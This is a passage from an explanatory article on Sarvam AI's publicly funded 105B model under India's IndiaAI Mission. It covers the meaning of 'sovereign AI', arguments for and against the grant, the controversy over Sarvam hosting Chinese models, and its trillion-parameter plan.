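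Sarvam 105B is somewhat smaller than the government's later figure. It is also unclear what kind of model the original figure of 70 billion parameters referred to. A conventional model of that size would use all its parameters for every token, almost seven times as many as Sarvam 105B uses.

A four-month delay is modest for a company's first models of this size, especially if the six months were meant to start when the chips arrived. *From Proposals to Products*, a review by the policy institute IMPRI, treats the launch as the programme's first major milestone.

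Sarvam released its models more openly than people first expected. Drishti IAS's *Sarvam to Build India’s First Indigenous AI Model* reported that the model would probably not be open source. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, then asked why privately funded startups were publishing their work while a taxpayer-subsidised model stayed closed. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* describes Sarvam's pledge to use permissive licences as a response to this pressure. Public funding may therefore have made the models more open, although the written terms required only a licence for the government.

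### What "sovereign" and "from scratch" mean

"From scratch" has a fairly clear technical meaning, which is that training began with random weights. "Sovereign" can mean several things, and Sarvam's models are sovereign in some of these senses but not others.

| Test | Do the models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training began with random weights | Probably. Sarvam and NVIDIA both say so, but there are no public training logs |
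| Training took place in India | Very likely. Government and company accounts agree |
| Indians control the training data | Partly. Sarvam chose the data, but some came from abroad and the full collection is private |
| Indians can control users' data | Yes, if they run the models on their own machines or trust an Indian host |
| The weights are open | Yes |
| The models don't depend on foreign chips, software or models | No |

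The government's India Science, Technology and Innovation Portal credits Yotta with infrastructure and NVIDIA with hardware support. NVIDIA also lists the InfiniBand network that connected the chips, and the datasets and software libraries described earlier. According to Dhruvaraj, NVIDIA has invested $75 million in Sarvam for a share of the company. The models' designs closely follow Chinese ones, and their tokenizer appears to start from Google's Gemma 3, although CIOL repeats Sarvam's statement that it built the tokenizer from scratch.

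Dependence on foreign chips matters less for the current models than for the next ones. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to India, Sarvam 105B would keep running on machines already in the country. But Sarvam would struggle to train a much larger model and, eventually, to replace broken hardware. Very few countries could avoid this problem, since almost none can make such chips.

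The missing data and code limit sovereignty in another way. If a ministry found that the model consistently misstated a land law, it could fine-tune the weights, but only Sarvam could search the training text for the source of the error and repeat the training without that text. Sarvam, a private Indian company, therefore has more control over the models than the Indian public does.

CIOL reports a different objection, that a model can't be truly sovereign if anyone can download it. That would be a problem if India wanted to keep the model from others, but the objection is weak if the goal is secure access for India, because foreign downloads don't reduce Indian users' access and public copies make the model harder to withdraw.

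Agarwal and Jain offer a more formal definition with three tiers:

- Tier 1, fully indigenous: an Indian organisation trains the model from scratch, on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data.
- Tier 2, India-led: an Indian organisation develops the model but may use foreign cloud computing, foreign training software or a mixture of Indian and global data.
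- Tier 3, India-adapted: an Indian organisation fine-tunes or otherwise adapts a foreign model.

Agarwal and Jain put both Sarvam models in Tier 1. That is reasonable given where the weights originated and where the models were trained, but the models also fit the description of Tier 2 because Sarvam used NVIDIA's training software and a mixture of Indian and global data. The tiers don't exclude each other, and Agarwal and Jain admit that terms such as "significant share" are hard to apply when developers don't publish details. They cite Sarvam's release post for the claim that the company trained from scratch on its own data, so their classification doesn't independently confirm that claim. Their employer, the Aadhaar agency, is also a Sarvam customer.

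The distinction is useful even among Sarvam's own models. Two earlier ones, Sarvam-M, built on a French model, and Sarvam-Translate, built on a Google model, belong in Tier 3. The mission also funds such work, including Avataar AI's video model Varya, which derives from an open Alibaba model and which Agarwal and Jain place in Tier 3.

### The case for public support

The usual argument for a sovereign model starts with language. In a white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Jain and Thakur write that foreign models under-represent Indian languages and cultures. Developers build many applications on the same model, so a bias in it can spread to all of them. An Indian developer also has more reason than Google or Alibaba to work on Santali or Bodo, whose speakers make up a tiny part of a global company's market.

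The test results only partly support this argument, since Gemma 4 31B, a free foreign model, did better than Sarvam 105B on most Indian-language tests. Public money may be easier to justify for the smaller languages, though there is little evidence yet of how well the new models handle them.

Supporters also want to keep Indian data in India. When Sarvam won the grant, Raghavan said that companies would be able to use AI "without sending their data beyond borders". He has since argued that with foreign services, "Indians pay for the tokens and then double-pay with their own data". Keeping data in India is a good reason to run models on Indian servers, but a much weaker reason to pay for training an Indian model, because those servers could run Gemma or DeepSeek just as privately.

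The argument from skills applies more directly to training. Choosing a data mixture, keeping thousands of chips working together and recovering from failed runs are hard to learn by fine-tuning someone else's model. Sarvam presented the project as work for "a new generation of Indian talent", and the minister responsible hoped the mission would bring researchers home. These skills should remain useful after the models are out of date. But other Indian teams would learn more if Sarvam published a full technical report and its training code.

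Finally, India could be cut off from foreign models. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported Raghavan's warning against depending on them. A foreign company or government could close an online service overnight. It couldn't delete copies of Gemma or Qwen that Indians had already downloaded, but it could stop releasing new versions. A domestic team that can train models is therefore a kind of insurance, and its value depends on how likely a cutoff is and how quickly old models become useless.

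### The case against

One objection is that the models are too far behind. In outside tests, Sarvam 105B scored below an older OpenAI model with a fifth as many parameters. Outlook Business' *Explained* cites the research firm Bernstein's warning that global technology giants could sideline India's efforts. These companies already have most of the users. Dhruvaraj reports that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India, Gemini 229 million and Claude 72 million.

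Supporters can reply that a public model doesn't need to win the consumer market. If a district office needs a model that runs on its own machines and answers in Odia, a model somewhat behind ChatGPT may be good enough. But the office could also run other open models, so Sarvam should be compared with the best of those as well as with ChatGPT.

Probably the best argument against the grant is that adapting a free model is cheaper. Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from a Mistral model, handled romanized text far better than the original. An adapted model keeps the original's limits, such as a tokenizer that is very inefficient for Odia. But developers can replace the tokenizer with extra training, and Gnani has built one for the NVIDIA model it adapts. The case for training from scratch therefore depends more on skills and insurance than on better results today.

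The cost is small for a national project. Even the full Rs 247 crore is less than two rupees for each person in India. veda.ng cites a press report that users were running only 7,418 of the 33,099 chips that approved providers had committed to the mission. If chips were also idle during Sarvam's six months, the grant kept few other researchers waiting. Spending could grow, though. Outlook Business reports that the government is considering a budget of about Rs 20,000 crore for the mission, nearly double the current one.

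Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, object to the policy more than to the company. They argue that India is backing selected champions without creating the conditions for a wider industry, and that its progress can't be measured by the number of companies chosen or chips allocated. The programme has at least become broader. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the programme had approved 20 proposals by July 2026, five of which had led to public releases.

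Agarwal and Jain suggest that future grants require developers to publish scores on a common set of tests, describe how they ran the tests, let outsiders repeat some of them, and retest a model when they update it. This would cost little compared with the chips, and it would have made the November change to Sarvam 105B's weights easier for users to follow.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In mid-November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a paid service that runs Sarvam's own model alongside open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that critics online asked why a company that had received public support for AI independence was selling Chinese AI.

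Kumar replied, "We haven't changed our motto. We continue to build AI models for India." He said building models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens brings in the revenue to sustain the work. Raghavan added that private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service.

Sarvam's usage and revenue figures make Kumar's argument plausible. The company says it serves more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone. At the list price of Rs 24.25 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token, that would bring in about Rs 1.1 crore a day. Sarvam's revenue for the whole financial year to March 2026 was Rs 45.1 crore, which Dhruvaraj gives as a thirtyfold increase in a year. Discounts and cheaper cached input could make the actual hosting income much lower, but hosting could still become a large part of Sarvam's business.

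Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government denied any misuse of the mission's support, which it had given for developing Indian models, and said Sarvam's commercial services were separate.

Outsiders can't confirm who paid for the chips because Sarvam hasn't published the purchase records, but the known facts fit its account. The public grant covered H100s for six months in a project that began in 2025, while Dhruvaraj says Sarvam's current supply is about 2,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Public money may still have helped indirectly, since the grant and the models it produced made Sarvam more attractive to private investors.

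Sarvam had already announced Indian hosting for leading AI models in July. Raghavan called the goal "token sovereignty" then, meaning that computers in India should handle more of the country's AI use. Running DeepSeek in Bengaluru meets that goal and keeps the data in India, but it does not reduce dependence on foreign models. The dispute arose partly because Sarvam used the word "sovereign" both for local hosting and for independence from foreign models.

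### The trillion-parameter plan

At the same July conference, Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many as Sarvam 105B. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company is training it from scratch in India to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Kumar expected it within six months, or by about the end of January 2027.

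Sarvam probably has enough chips for a run of this kind. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, used about 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. By the rule used earlier for Sarvam's models, training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the estimate for Sarvam 105B. Two thousand Blackwell chips working at 40% of their top speed could do that many in about three weeks. Sarvam also needs chips for its customers and experiments, and Dhruvaraj reports that the company wants to expand to 10,000 chips.

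Matching the leading models will be much harder than reaching a trillion parameters. Coding is one of the planned strengths, but Sarvam 105B failed almost all the difficult command-line tasks in outside tests. The companies Sarvam hopes to challenge also have far more computing power for experiments and reinforcement learning.

In late August Sarvam was still building the model. As of early December 2026 there is no sign that it has released the weights or any test results, though its deadline is almost two months away. It is unclear whether the IndiaAI Mission will pay for any of the training.
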